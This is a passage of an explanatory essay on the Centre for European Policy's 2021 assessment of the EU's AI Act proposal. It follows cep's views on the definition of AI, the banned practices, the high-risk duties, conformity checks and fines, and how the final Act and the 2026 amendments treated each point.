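# Anselm Küsters and the Centre for European Policy on the EU's 2021 AI Act proposal

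## The 2021 proposal, cep and the authors of its analysis

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 21 April 2021. That December the Centre for European Policy (Centrum für Europäische Politik, or cep), a free-market think tank in Freiburg and Berlin, published an assessment of the draft. cep is separate from CEPS, a Brussels institute with a similar name.

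Matthias Kullas, an economist, and Lukas Harta, a lawyer, wrote the assessment. Anselm Küsters, who now heads cep's work on digital policy and AI, was not a co-author. He joined cep in 2022 and first commented on the draft in *AI as Systemic Risk in a Polycrisis*, a paper of 13 December 2022 about AI systems that fail in times of crisis. He cites Kullas and Harta there in a footnote, next to a passage on which systems the draft treats as high-risk. Kullas and Harta accepted the Commission's method of grading AI systems by risk, but Küsters doubted that it would be enough.

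The footnote in Küsters's paper dates the analysis to 13 December 2021, while cep's website gives 14 December. Table.Media's *Experts call for improvements to AI regulation* (2021), a news report of 14 December, also credits Kullas and Harta as the two authors.

### The think tank and its people

cep belongs to a non-profit foundation that also funds it. In the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik's *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025*, a report in the German parliament's lobby register, the foundation describes its purpose as research and education in support of a liberal economic and social order. A year before the AI analysis, cep (2020) was blunter and listed "Minimising regulation and bureaucracy in the EU" among its aims. It had 24 staff at the time, with its experts split evenly between economists and lawyers, so the pairing of Kullas and Harta was typical of the house.

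cep also calls itself independent of vested interests and neutral in party politics. That is a claim about parties. On the question of how far the state should regulate markets it has a declared position, since cep judges EU proposals by what it calls "liberal, market-based ordoeconomics". The "ordo" comes from ordoliberalism, a German school of thought in which the state sets firm general rules for competition and otherwise leaves the market alone.

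The analysis, number 27 of 2021, came out in German in two versions, both titled *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz*. The short version (Kullas and Harta 2021) lists points for and against the proposal, then comments briefly on the main provisions. The full version (Harta and Kullas 2021), which reverses the order of the names, describes the draft in five pages and assesses it in two, first on economic and then on legal grounds. Several objections appear only in those two pages. In English, cep files the work as a "cepPolicyBrief", the format it reserves for concise reviews of EU proposals, according to its *Publications Archive*. Küsters's 2022 paper is a "cepAdhoc", a comment on a current issue.

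Harta had already written about some of these issues. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options ahead of a draft law, and Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020) assessed it for cep in *Weissbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*. The 2021 analysis refers to that assessment.

According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Dr. Anselm Küsters*, Küsters studied history, German and economics in Heidelberg, economic history at Oxford and European law in Würzburg. His method is text mining, the use of software to find patterns in the wording of large numbers of documents. For one project, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory's *Dr. Anselm Küsters*, he analysed all 1,009 speeches that European Central Bank board members gave between 2007 and 2015 to see whether they drew on lessons from the past. His doctorate dealt with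 ordoliberal ideas in EU competition law, and cep's own outlook is close to ordoliberalism. As of 2026 he is head of digitalisation and AI at cep and scientific director of its new Nordic office in Helsinki.

### How the proposal works

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power to. For the AI Act, the European Commission relied mainly on the EU's power to make rules for the internal market, in which goods and services cross borders freely. In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the Commission reasoned that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and that a patchwork of national laws would split the market and leave companies unsure which rules applied to them. It called the internal market its primary aim; the second was to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A single set of protective requirements for the whole EU would serve both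 aims. The Commission also chose to propose a regulation, which applies in every member state without a national law to carry it out.

Many of the proposal's mechanisms come from product safety law. A manufacturer of lifts or toys already has to show that its product meets EU requirements before selling it, and the Commission extended that idea to AI. If such a product contains AI, the existing check on the product would also cover the AI. Cars and aircraft fall under separate legislation, so the proposal would not apply to them directly, but the EU would have to take the proposal's requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws.

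The proposal covers three groups of people and organisations:

- providers, meaning whoever develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market or into service there under its own name, wherever they are based;
- users in the EU, meaning businesses and public bodies that use an AI system;
- providers and users outside the EU, if the results of the system are used inside it.

If an American company sells recruitment software to a firm in Munich, the American company is a provider under the proposal and has to meet the same requirements as a German competitor. The Munich firm is a user. The applicants are neither providers nor users, and neither is someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home. If the Munich firm sends its applications to a contractor in India, who runs them through a program there and sends back a ranking, the proposal also covers the contractor, because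 the ranking enters the EU even though the program does not.

These companies' obligations under the law would depend on the level of risk. The proposal is usually described as having four risk tiers, and eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, a news item in a journal on European criminal law, gives an example of each.

The proposal bans a few practices outright. The best-known is social scoring by public authorities. For example, an office rates how trustworthy residents are from their behaviour, and people with low ratings then suffer in some unrelated matter. The Commission also wanted tight limits on police use of live facial recognition in public places.

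High-risk systems are legal, but only if they meet strict requirements. A system can end up in this tier in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as medical devices do. Or it may have one of the sensitive uses that the Commission listed in eight fields. Harta and Kullas give examples from each:

- biometrics: identifying people at a distance;
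- critical infrastructure: safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heat and electricity;
- education: deciding who gets a place, or marking pupils' work;
- employment: assessing candidates in job interviews;
- essential services: checking whether someone is creditworthy;
- law enforcement: predicting whether a person will offend again;
- migration and border control: checking that documents are genuine;
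- justice: helping courts to establish facts and to interpret and apply the law.

Under the second route, whether a system is high-risk depends much more on its use than on its technology. The same software is high-risk when it marks a university entrance exam but not when it marks a pub quiz. Harta and Kullas liked this approach. They pointed out that many AI systems serve both sensitive and harmless purposes, so listing specific uses keeps costs down for all the others.

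The Commission could add new uses to the list within the eight fields by delegated act, which avoids the full legislative procedure, provided that they are about as dangerous as those already there. It could not add a ninth field this way. Although cep wants less regulation, Harta and Kullas did not object to this power. They called it far-reaching but lawful because the draft sets out how the Commission must compare the risks, and they thought the normal procedure might be too slow for a technology that changes this fast.

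Chatbots are the standard example of the next tier, which people often label "limited risk". The provider has to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Kullas and Harta used a different and more exact name, "risk-independent" transparency duties, since the duty to inform follows from what a system does and applies whether or not the system is also high-risk. A program that interviews job applicants by chat would carry both sets of duties. (In cep's English press statement the phrase became "risk-dependent", which is the opposite.)

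All other AI systems, such as spam filters, would face no new obligations. The Commission and the member states would only encourage providers to draw up voluntary codes of conduct, under which they could apply some of the high-risk requirements or make commitments on sustainability or access for disabled people.

National authorities would enforce the law. A European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission and made up of those authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor, would help them apply it in the same way across the EU. Harta and Kullas considered the board too weak. They wanted it to be able to act on its own initiative and to issue recommendations that national authorities would have to either follow or give reasons for not following. This would have shifted some influence from the Commission to the member states.

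### cep's verdict

In the short version, Kullas and Harta made two points in favour of the proposal. They wrote that the strict requirements for high-risk systems are appropriate because those systems are more dangerous, and that the duties to inform will make the public more willing to accept AI.

Kullas and Harta made five main criticisms of the draft. Two would ease the burden on companies. They considered the definition of AI too broad and wanted the Commission to specify how providers can meet the high-risk requirements. The other three called for stricter rules, even though cep is committed to minimal regulation. Kullas and Harta wanted the rules on social scoring to cover private companies as well as public authorities. They wanted more than a duty to inform for systems that read people's emotions or sort them by traits such as ethnic origin, and they found the protection of personal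 data inadequate.

The press statement leans further in that direction. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act (cepPolicyBrief COM2021 206)* (2021), cep called the proposals "largely positive" and unique in the world, then set out only its three demands for stricter rules, with a paragraph on social scoring in China. It left out its two complaints on behalf of companies, so a journalist who read nothing else could have taken cep for a privacy group.

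The full version is more critical. Harta and Kullas opened their economic assessment by objecting to the idea of a law about AI. They argued that regulation should be neutral between technologies, and that this one puts AI at a disadvantage against older technologies that do the same job. They would have preferred the Commission to regulate the harms it was worried about, whatever tool causes them. This objection is hard to reconcile with "largely positive" unless the praise was for the design of the tiers and the doubts were about the decision to write an AI law at all, which seems to me the fairest reading of the two documents together. That reading also explains why the same authors could ask for both a narrower definition of AI and tougher rules on particular uses of it.

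In both versions, Kullas and Harta praised the territorial scope. They expected EU and non-EU companies to compete on equal terms because the rules also bind foreign providers. They also welcomed the rule on results used in the EU because it stops companies from avoiding the law by running their systems abroad. The equal terms apply only to business in the EU, and they depend on whether authorities can in practice enforce the rules against a provider with no office in Europe. Kullas and Harta did not discuss this enforcement question.

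They had no complaint about the EU's right to act, and they agreed with the Commission's choice of treaty powers. One of cep's stated causes is subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should leave alone what member states can do well enough themselves. Their entire assessment of it was the word "Unproblematisch" (unproblematic).

When they wrote, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still had to agree on the text of the draft, and neither had adopted a position. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week before Küsters published his paper. Negotiators for the two reached a political deal in December 2023, and the final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU amended it in 2026.

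## The definition of AI, the bans and the disclosure duties

### What counts as AI

None of the proposal's duties apply to a program that falls outside its definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) has two conditions. The software must pursue goals that people have set and produce results, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence its surroundings. Most software does that, so the other condition does the sorting: the developers must have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I, which the Commission could update. The list has three families:

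- machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples;
- logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which experts write down facts and rules and the program draws conclusions from them;
- statistical methods, among them Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), together with techniques for searching and optimising.

Kullas and Harta objected that the proposed definition covers many programs that companies have used for years and that are logic-based rather than "intelligent". In the full version of their analysis, they wanted the definition to take into account whether a system learns and makes decisions autonomously. In the short version, they wanted it to cover only systems that do.

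Many others made the same complaint in 2021. The industry body DigitalEurope (2021) called the definition "too wide". Seven national AI associations wrote in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the definition covered almost any software, existing or future. In the same month as cep, Barczentewicz and Mueller's *Report on the definition of 'AI' in the EU AI Regulation* (2021) warned of significant costs.

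A good reply to all of them is that the Commission paired its broad definition with a list of categories and uses, as Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out. The draft counts a spam filter as an AI system but adds no new duties for it. CEPS, a Brussels institute with a similar name, argued that a broad definition is key to the law's success, though it wanted the EU's AI Office to be able to adapt the law to particular sectors.

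The definition matters mostly within the listed uses, which include checking creditworthiness. Suppose one bank uses a rule that an employee wrote in 1995 to refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed a third of their income or who has missed a payment in the past two years. Another bank uses a model trained on twenty years of repayment records, and the model refuses exactly the same people. It makes no difference to a rejected applicant which bank they went to.

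Under the draft, both programs probably count as AI, the 1995 rule as a very simple expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts). Both would then be high-risk. cep was therefore right that the definition covers old, logic-based software. But this may not be a fault, because under cep's own definition the learned model would be subject to all the duties for high-risk systems and the hand-written rule to none, although they do the same thing to the same people.

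That result conflicts with Kullas and Harta's call for technology neutrality one paragraph earlier in the full version. In the loan example, the Commission's broad definition is the more neutral of the two. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Act Should Be Tech Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023) also contains both the complaint about breadth and the call for neutrality. One could read the narrow definition as a fallback that would limit the scope of an AI law if there had to be one, but Kullas and Harta did not put it that way.

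Their alternative to an AI law fits the principle much better. They would prohibit machines from making decisions that considerably affect the rights of a person or company if no human can correct the decision, for instance because its logic is too complex to check. This test does not depend on the technique. The 1995 rule passes because anyone at the bank can read it, and so does a learned model that amounts to a short table of points. A model that nobody at the bank can follow fails unless someone can still overturn its refusals. But an employee who is allowed to overturn 500 refusals a day may in practice overturn none, and the test does not cover face scanning that leads to no decision.

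The final Act drops the list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system must operate with some autonomy, and it "may" adapt after deployment but need not. This gave cep at most half of what it wanted. The autonomy requirement is also easy to meet. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program meets it by turning typed input into an output that no human has specified exactly.

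The cep did not get its way on logic-based software. The definition now excludes programs that only execute rules written by humans, so it probably excludes the 1995 rule. But the Commission still counts expert systems as AI, such as early medical diagnosis programs that reasoned from doctors' knowledge to conclusions about a patient's symptoms. It sets no threshold between a program with two fixed conditions and one that chains together four hundred. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but left the definition unchanged. Its new list of AI types, for use in approving testing bodies, includes "expert and knowledge-based systems".

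It is also unclear whether the learned model counts as AI. The Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up long-established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", because they do not go beyond basic data processing. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of facts about an applicant into a probability, and banks have scored borrowers with it for decades. A bank could therefore argue that its scorecard is exempt. But the Commission's examples of excluded systems come from weather models and satellite bandwidth, and it treats fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

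Lawyers at Linklaters, in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, doubted that the grey area matters much in practice, since the sophisticated technology behind the regulated uses will often clearly be AI. Credit scoring looks like an exception. Two banks that refuse the same people can now face different duties, which makes cep's neutrality objection stronger against the final Act than against the draft. Ebers (2024) still describes the definition as overly broad.

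### Manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the proposal bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques" beyond a person's consciousness to distort their behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause someone "physical or psychological harm". Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting a group's weaknesses due to age or disability, if this causes or is likely to cause the same kinds of harm. The Commission did not define "subliminal" or either kind of harm.

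Kullas and Harta wanted definitions of both. They wrote that the text as it stood might cover any AI-supported advertisement that gets a person to do something they may later regret. That reading is too broad. Someone who buys shoes after seeing an advertisement has consciously perceived it, and buying shoes they don't need is unlikely to count as psychological harm. A harder case is an advertiser whose software times the advertisement for an evening when a customer is lonely. The customer sees the advertisement but doesn't know about the timing. It is unclear from the draft whether that is subliminal, so the request for a definition was fair.

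Others thought the ban too weak. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal critique published a few months before cep's, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) expected it to have little practical effect. They found the Commission's examples close to fantasy: an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for too long, and a talking doll that lures a child into dangerous games. They argued that real harm often builds up over months without any single event serious enough to count. They also argued that few sellers would admit they intended to manipulate people, and that a seller could offer a general tool and leave the customer to configure it. EU consumer law, they noted, already prohibits much of this. cep, by contrast, thought the same wording put ordinary advertising at risk.

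The lawmakers moved towards both. Under *Article 5* of the final Act, the ban also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies even if the distortion is unintended. The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the harm must be "significant" but no longer has to be physical or psychological. Poverty and other social or economic circumstances now count as weaknesses that a system must not exploit. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) adds that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, which addresses cep's worry almost word for word. In February 2025 the Commission gave deceptive designs that use AI to push people into substantial financial commitments as an example of what is banned, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*.

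### Social scoring

The proposal bans social scoring by public authorities and anyone acting for them. The ban applies only if the rating disadvantages people in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or disadvantages them in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

Kullas and Harta wanted the same rules for private companies, since social networks and cloud providers also hold enough personal data to score people. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also saw no clear reason to exempt the private sector. They pointed out that companies control deliveries, telecommunications and transport, and that exclusion from these can hurt people as much as exclusion from a public service.

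cep's press statement describes the demand as a ban for private providers. The full version is milder. There, Kullas and Harta would allow companies to score people who have received clear information, outside the small print, and have effectively consented. They also wanted to stop anyone from getting round the ban by using scores that a third party has produced. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had spotted a similar gap: if a public body hires freelancers from a ranking that LinkedIn offers to everyone, is LinkedIn liable?

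The consent condition is the weak part of cep's plan because consent only protects people who can refuse. A tenant in a city with few flats will agree to a landlord's scoring system however clearly the landlord explains it. cep's word "effectively" might exclude such cases, but Kullas and Harta did not say how.

In the final Act the ban covers public and private bodies alike and has no exception for consent, so as written it is stricter than cep's full version. It still applies only where one of the two disadvantages results, and it is hard to decide which settings count as "unrelated". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether credit card records and welfare payments belong to the same context because both concern money.

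cep's neutrality argument has its best case here. Kullas and Harta could not see why the EU should ban social scoring only when someone does it with AI. Suppose a town's officials write a table of points for good and bad conduct and apply it in a spreadsheet. Under the 2025 guidelines a standard spreadsheet with fixed, human-written rules is not an AI system, so the ban does not apply, although data protection law might still stop the town. If software had learned the same table from data, the ban would apply. The narrower the definition of AI, the larger this gap becomes, and cep had asked for a narrower definition.

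Nobody knows yet how authorities will interpret these provisions. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. About a year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no regulator had announced any action under them.

### Face recognition by the police

Article 5(1)(d) of the proposal restricts "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as software that compares every face on a station's cameras with a police list as people walk past. Police may use it in public places only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

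- to look for particular victims of crime or missing children;
- to avert a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in a crime that allows a European Arrest Warrant and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it, though approval can come afterwards in urgent cases. Other uses, such as crowd control by a private company, fall under general data protection law. Identification from recorded footage is only classed as high-risk, so it is legal under certain conditions.

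Kullas and Harta considered the restriction right but too narrow. They argued that it makes no essential difference to the people on camera whether the police identify them at once or 24 hours later. This is hard to dispute as a point about privacy, because police who identify demonstrators the next morning learn the same thing about them as police who do it live. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius used the example of protests to make the same criticism. But a false match on a live system may lead officers to stop an innocent person within minutes, while a recording leaves time to check.

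cep proposed a different dividing line, based on how long the recording lasts and the reason for it. The law should prohibit identification that runs continuously or over a long period without being limited to a particular past event, such as a robbery caught on video. That would stop a camera network from tracking everyone in a town centre for months, live or not. Read literally, however, it would let the police identify everyone at a single afternoon's demonstration, because one afternoon is neither continuous nor long. The reason for the search protects people better than its duration does.

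The EU's data protection authorities wanted to go much further and prohibit all automated recognition of people in public places. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised two problems that cep did not mention. The draft restricts only the use of live systems, so European companies could still sell them to repressive governments abroad. It also requires approval for each "individual use" but does not make clear whether that means one operation or a standing search for everyone on a list of missing children.

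The final Act keeps the distinction between live and later identification. For live use, it raises the minimum from three years to four and allows searches for suspects only for a fixed list of serious offences. For recorded footage, it adds something close to cep's "reason" test. Police may not use identification in an untargeted way, without a link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or a particular missing person. A targeted search for a suspect generally needs approval within 48 hours. The rules for recorded footage are in the high-risk part of the Act, which, after the 2026 amendments, applies to such systems only from 2 December 2027.

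The police rules also explain why the proposal needs two treaty powers. Most of it rests on the internal market power, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Kullas and Harta reasoned that limits on police surveillance cannot rest on a power over trade and need Article 16, on data protection. The Commission had divided the rules between the two articles in the same way. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried more that a fully harmonised EU law under Article 114 can prevent member states from adopting stricter rules. Oddly, cep did not discuss this, although it campaigns for subsidiarity.

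### Emotions, appearance and the duty to inform

Article 52 of the proposal sets out the disclosure duties, including the one for chatbots. Anyone who uses AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people by age, sex, ethnic origin or sexual or political orientation from biometric data, must tell the people concerned. Anyone who makes a deepfake, meaning an artificial image, recording or video that passes for real, must label it.

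Kullas and Harta wanted people to be told before they interact with an AI system or see a deepfake. This is a small, sensible change, since a caller who learns only at the end of a conversation that the voice was a machine can no longer decide whether to talk to it. The final Act requires disclosure at the latest at the first interaction or exposure. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and those with systems already on the market on that date had until 2 December to comply.

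Kullas and Harta thought a notice was far too little for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which they considered a serious intrusion into private life. A shop could put up a sign and then use its cameras to guess every customer's mood. They wanted the law to allow such systems only for purposes on a closed list, and only if the systems reliably give correct results. They doubted that anyone can read a person's politics or sexuality from their appearance.

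The closed list matters more than the proof of accuracy. Proof of accuracy protects people from a wrong label, but software that could accurately detect who is gay would be more dangerous than software that guesses. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also considered the transparency rules for categorisation weak, and noted that even these had exceptions for law enforcement.

The final Act lists what is forbidden and leaves the rest legal. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Other emotion recognition is high-risk. A shop may therefore use cameras to detect customers' moods if it informs them and, from December 2027, meets the high-risk requirements. Under cep's approach,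 the shop could have done so only if the law listed that use as permitted.

The final Act also bans two practices that neither the Commission nor cep had proposed to prohibit. One is predicting solely from a profile or personality traits that a person will commit a crime. The other is indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases.

### The prohibitions added in 2026

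The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added two bans that have applied since 2 December, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. The second covers those that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and was mainly a response to "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs.

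The European Parliament and Council treated sellers and users differently. A business or public body that uses a system breaks the law only if it does so for the purpose of making such material. A seller breaks it by selling a system designed for this purpose. A seller also breaks it by selling a general image generator from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes, unless the seller has built in reasonable safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output. For this kind of harm, the rule closes the loophole that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found in the manipulation ban, which let a seller offer a general tool and deny any bad intention.

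cep's neutrality objection applies to the new bans as well. A person who makes the same fake picture by hand in an ordinary photo editor is outside the AI Act, and the victim has to rely on criminal law and on national rules that protect privacy and a person's image. The lawmakers' reason for singling out AI was scale, since these systems make the abuse possible in large numbers. That is probably the best general answer to cep on neutrality: a ban on a tool can make sense when the tool turns a rare and laborious wrong into a cheap and common one. It works well for nudification apps. It is less convincing for a town's table of points, which a spreadsheet can apply to every resident just as cheaply.

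## High-risk systems: duties, checks, fines and costs

### Which systems are high-risk

A system is high-risk either because of the regulated product it belongs to or because Annex III of the proposal lists its use. Kullas and Harta expected the list to keep costs down for other systems because it is closed. For example, a company may sell the same text-sorting software to a personnel department for ranking CVs and to a mail-order firm for sorting complaints. Only ranking CVs brings the high-risk duties, so the mail-order firm does not pay for them.

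Kullas and Harta thought the Commission's power to add high-risk uses by delegated act was broad but lawful. The EU treaties allow such a power only for non-essential parts of a law and within limits that the law sets. Here the Commission would have to weigh how likely and severe the harm from a new use is, how far people depend on the system and how vulnerable they are. Kullas and Harta thought the same of the power to update the list of AI techniques, although their reasons fit that list less well. The lawmakers later dropped that power.

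The final Act keeps the Commission's power to change the list of high-risk uses. According to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also block an individual delegated act within three months.

Lawmakers added an exemption from the high-risk class that neither the Commission nor cep had proposed. Under Article 6 of the final Act, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs to a uniform layout could qualify, but one that ranks applicants could not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasons and register the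 system. The Commission later proposed to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a lighter form, according to Freshfields.

### One CV-screening tool and its duties

In the earlier example, an American company sells recruitment software to a firm in Munich. Suppose the software scores each applicant, and that it learned to do so from records of whom earlier customers hired.

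Article 10 of the proposal requires the company to develop the tool with data that are representative, free of errors and complete. Kullas and Harta considered this impossible. They gave the example of a system that learns from a company's staff data, which will never be complete because the company keeps hiring people. The system's decisions will therefore improve over time. They were right about the wording, because among a hundred thousand CVs, some will contain a wrong date. They could have pressed the point further, because under the draft a provider that missed this impossible standard risked fines in the highest band, the same band as for banned practices.

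Article 10 of the final Act settles cep's objection with a more lenient rule. The data must be representative enough for the tool's purpose, but they need to be correct and complete only "to the best extent possible".

Complete and correct data can still do harm. If earlier customers hired mostly men, software trained on an accurate record of their decisions learns to prefer men. The final Act requires the provider to look for and correct such biases. To find out whether the tool marks down applicants of a particular ethnic origin, the company may need to know their origin, which data protection law makes hard to collect. The Act allows the company to use this sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and the company must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The 2026 amendments extended the permission to users such as the Munich firm.

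Article 13 of the proposal requires the tool to be transparent enough for the Munich firm to interpret its scores. Under Article 15 it must also be sufficiently accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Kullas and Harta objected that even providers often do not know the logical steps their systems take to reach a result. They wanted standards or something similar to spell out what these duties mean.

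The duty is narrower than their objection suggests. A recruiter can use a score of 72 sensibly without knowing how the software computed it, if the company explains what the score predicts, how often it is wrong and which jobs it has not been tested for. But the draft does not specify how much of this information is enough, so the request for standards was a good one. Accuracy is even harder to define. It could mean correctly predicting whom a recruiter would have chosen or who would do the job well, and the second is hard to check because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done. The vagueness remains, and a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service cites work by Luca Holst and colleagues, who still want lawmakers to define "transparency".

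Under Article 9, the company must identify the tool's risks over its whole life and keep them at an acceptable level. Kullas and Harta pointed out that the company depends on its customers for the necessary information, since the applications are in Munich. They made the same point about Article 11, which requires the company to keep its technical documentation up to date. The draft partly addresses this problem by obliging users to monitor the system and tell the provider about risks they notice. But it does not oblige them to hand over the records in which the provider might find risks that the users missed.

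cep also thought lifelong monitoring unnecessary for systems that stay the same after sale, and wanted stricter rules for systems that keep learning. This makes sense for testing. An inspector who tests a fixed program in March has tested the program that will run in October, while a learning program may have changed by then. But a fixed program can go wrong because its surroundings change. If the Munich firm starts to recruit nurses with a tool that learned from engineers' CVs, the scores get worse although nobody has touched the code. Kullas and Harta were right to ask for more control over learning systems and wrong to think that the others need no monitoring.

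The final Act keeps the lifelong duty for both. Under Article 43, a provider must have a system assessed again after a substantial modification, but changes in a learning system do not count if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The draft already contained this rule. It helps providers who can foresee how their system will develop, whereas cep had wanted stricter rules for learning systems in general.

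### Who checks the systems

The company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells the tool. The law firm Dechert (2021) traces this requirement to EU product safety law. Under that law, some manufacturers assess their own products and others need an independent body, depending on the product and its risks. The Commission used both methods for AI, and the lawmakers largely kept its division between them.

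| System | Who checks under the 2021 proposal | Who checks under the final Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | The provider, if it follows a harmonised standard; otherwise a notified body | The same, now also for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation |
| All other listed uses, including CV screening | The provider | The provider |
| AI in regulated products | The outside body that already checks the product | Whoever checks the product under existing law; this can be the manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards for both the product and the AI |

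The American company would therefore check its own tool. It would compare its documentation and working methods with the legal requirements and then sign a declaration that the tool meets them.

Kullas and Harta called self-assessment "verfehlt" (misguided). They wanted independent third parties to carry out every check, because a company may examine its own product superficially. This is probably the most burdensome demand in their analysis, although their think tank campaigns against bureaucracy. They raised concerns about small firms only in connection with fines. The European Commission estimated in its impact assessment that verifying compliance would cost €3,000 to €7,500 per application. That fee would matter far more to a start-up with five employees than to a large software company, and months of waiting for an appointment could cost the start-up more than the fee itself.

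In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission defended self-assessment on the grounds that AI is a very innovative sector and that expertise in auditing it was only starting to build up. Self-assessment is also quicker for companies and doesn't require them to show their trade secrets to outsiders. Later events supported the Commission's point about expertise. By 2025 member states were behind schedule in setting up the conformity assessment system, even though only a minority of listed uses can require a notified body. Under cep's plan, every provider of a CV-screening tool would also have been waiting for a notified body.

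A shortage of inspectors is a reason to delay outside checks, but it does not make self-assessment reliable. Outside checks also have a weakness, because providers can usually choose their notified body, and one known for strictness may lose customers. The exception is biometric systems for the police and for immigration and asylum authorities, which a public supervisory authority checks.

cep may yet get its way. Article 43 allows the Commission to require outside checks for the other listed uses by delegated act, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

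### Inspections, the Board and fines

Once a system is on the market, national authorities supervise it. The proposal gives them unrestricted access to the provider's datasets, including remotely, and access to its source code if they justify the request. Kullas and Harta accepted that access to the data makes supervision easier. But they wanted the Commission to explain how this duty fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because providers often store datasets only briefly or not at all, especially if they contain personal data. They regarded source code as an essential trade secret that authorities should see only as a last resort, and remote access as a serious security risk.

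Lawmakers accepted the point about source code. Under Article 74 of the final Act, authorities may see the code only if they need it to assess the system and if tests based on the data and documents have not been enough. The Act still allows remote access, subject to security safeguards.

On the European Artificial Intelligence Board, cep got half of what it wanted. A representative of a member state now chairs the Board instead of the Commission, and the Board can issue recommendations on its own initiative, but national authorities can ignore these without giving reasons. The 2026 amendments then moved power towards the Commission, whereas Kullas and Harta had wanted to strengthen the national authorities against it. The Commission's AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those in very large online platforms and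 search engines. The AI Office supervises the American company's CV tool if the company built it on its own model, but a national authority does so if the company licensed the model from another company.

Kullas and Harta also considered the fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover unreasonably high. They could see no reason for a maximum 50% higher than the GDPR's, which is €20 million or 4%. The higher maximum applied to banned practices, unlawful live face recognition and breaches of the data duty. For most other breaches, the draft set the same maximum as the GDPR.

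They were most concerned about the combination of high fines and vague terms. Courts would need years to work out what "sufficiently transparent" means, and new technology would keep raising new questions. Small companies are less able than large ones to pay lawyers and survive a mistake, so they may decide not to develop the system at all.

Kullas and Harta did not calculate the maximum fine for a small start-up, which would have helped their case most. The draft sets the maximum at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, 6% is €120,000, so the fixed sum of €30 million applies, which is fifteen times its turnover. No authority is likely to impose that on so small a firm, but an investor cannot rule it out.

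Under *Chapter XII* of the final Act, the maximum is:

- €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices;
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including the data duty;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information.

The maximum fine is still the higher figure for large companies, but it is now the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. The start-up's maximum for a breach of the high-risk duties is therefore €60,000. In 2026 lawmakers extended this rule to slightly larger firms, known as small mid-caps, except for banned practices. The maximum for banned practices is now 75% above the GDPR's, so cep lost that argument, though the maximum for high-risk systems is 25% below the GDPR's.

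### What the duties cost

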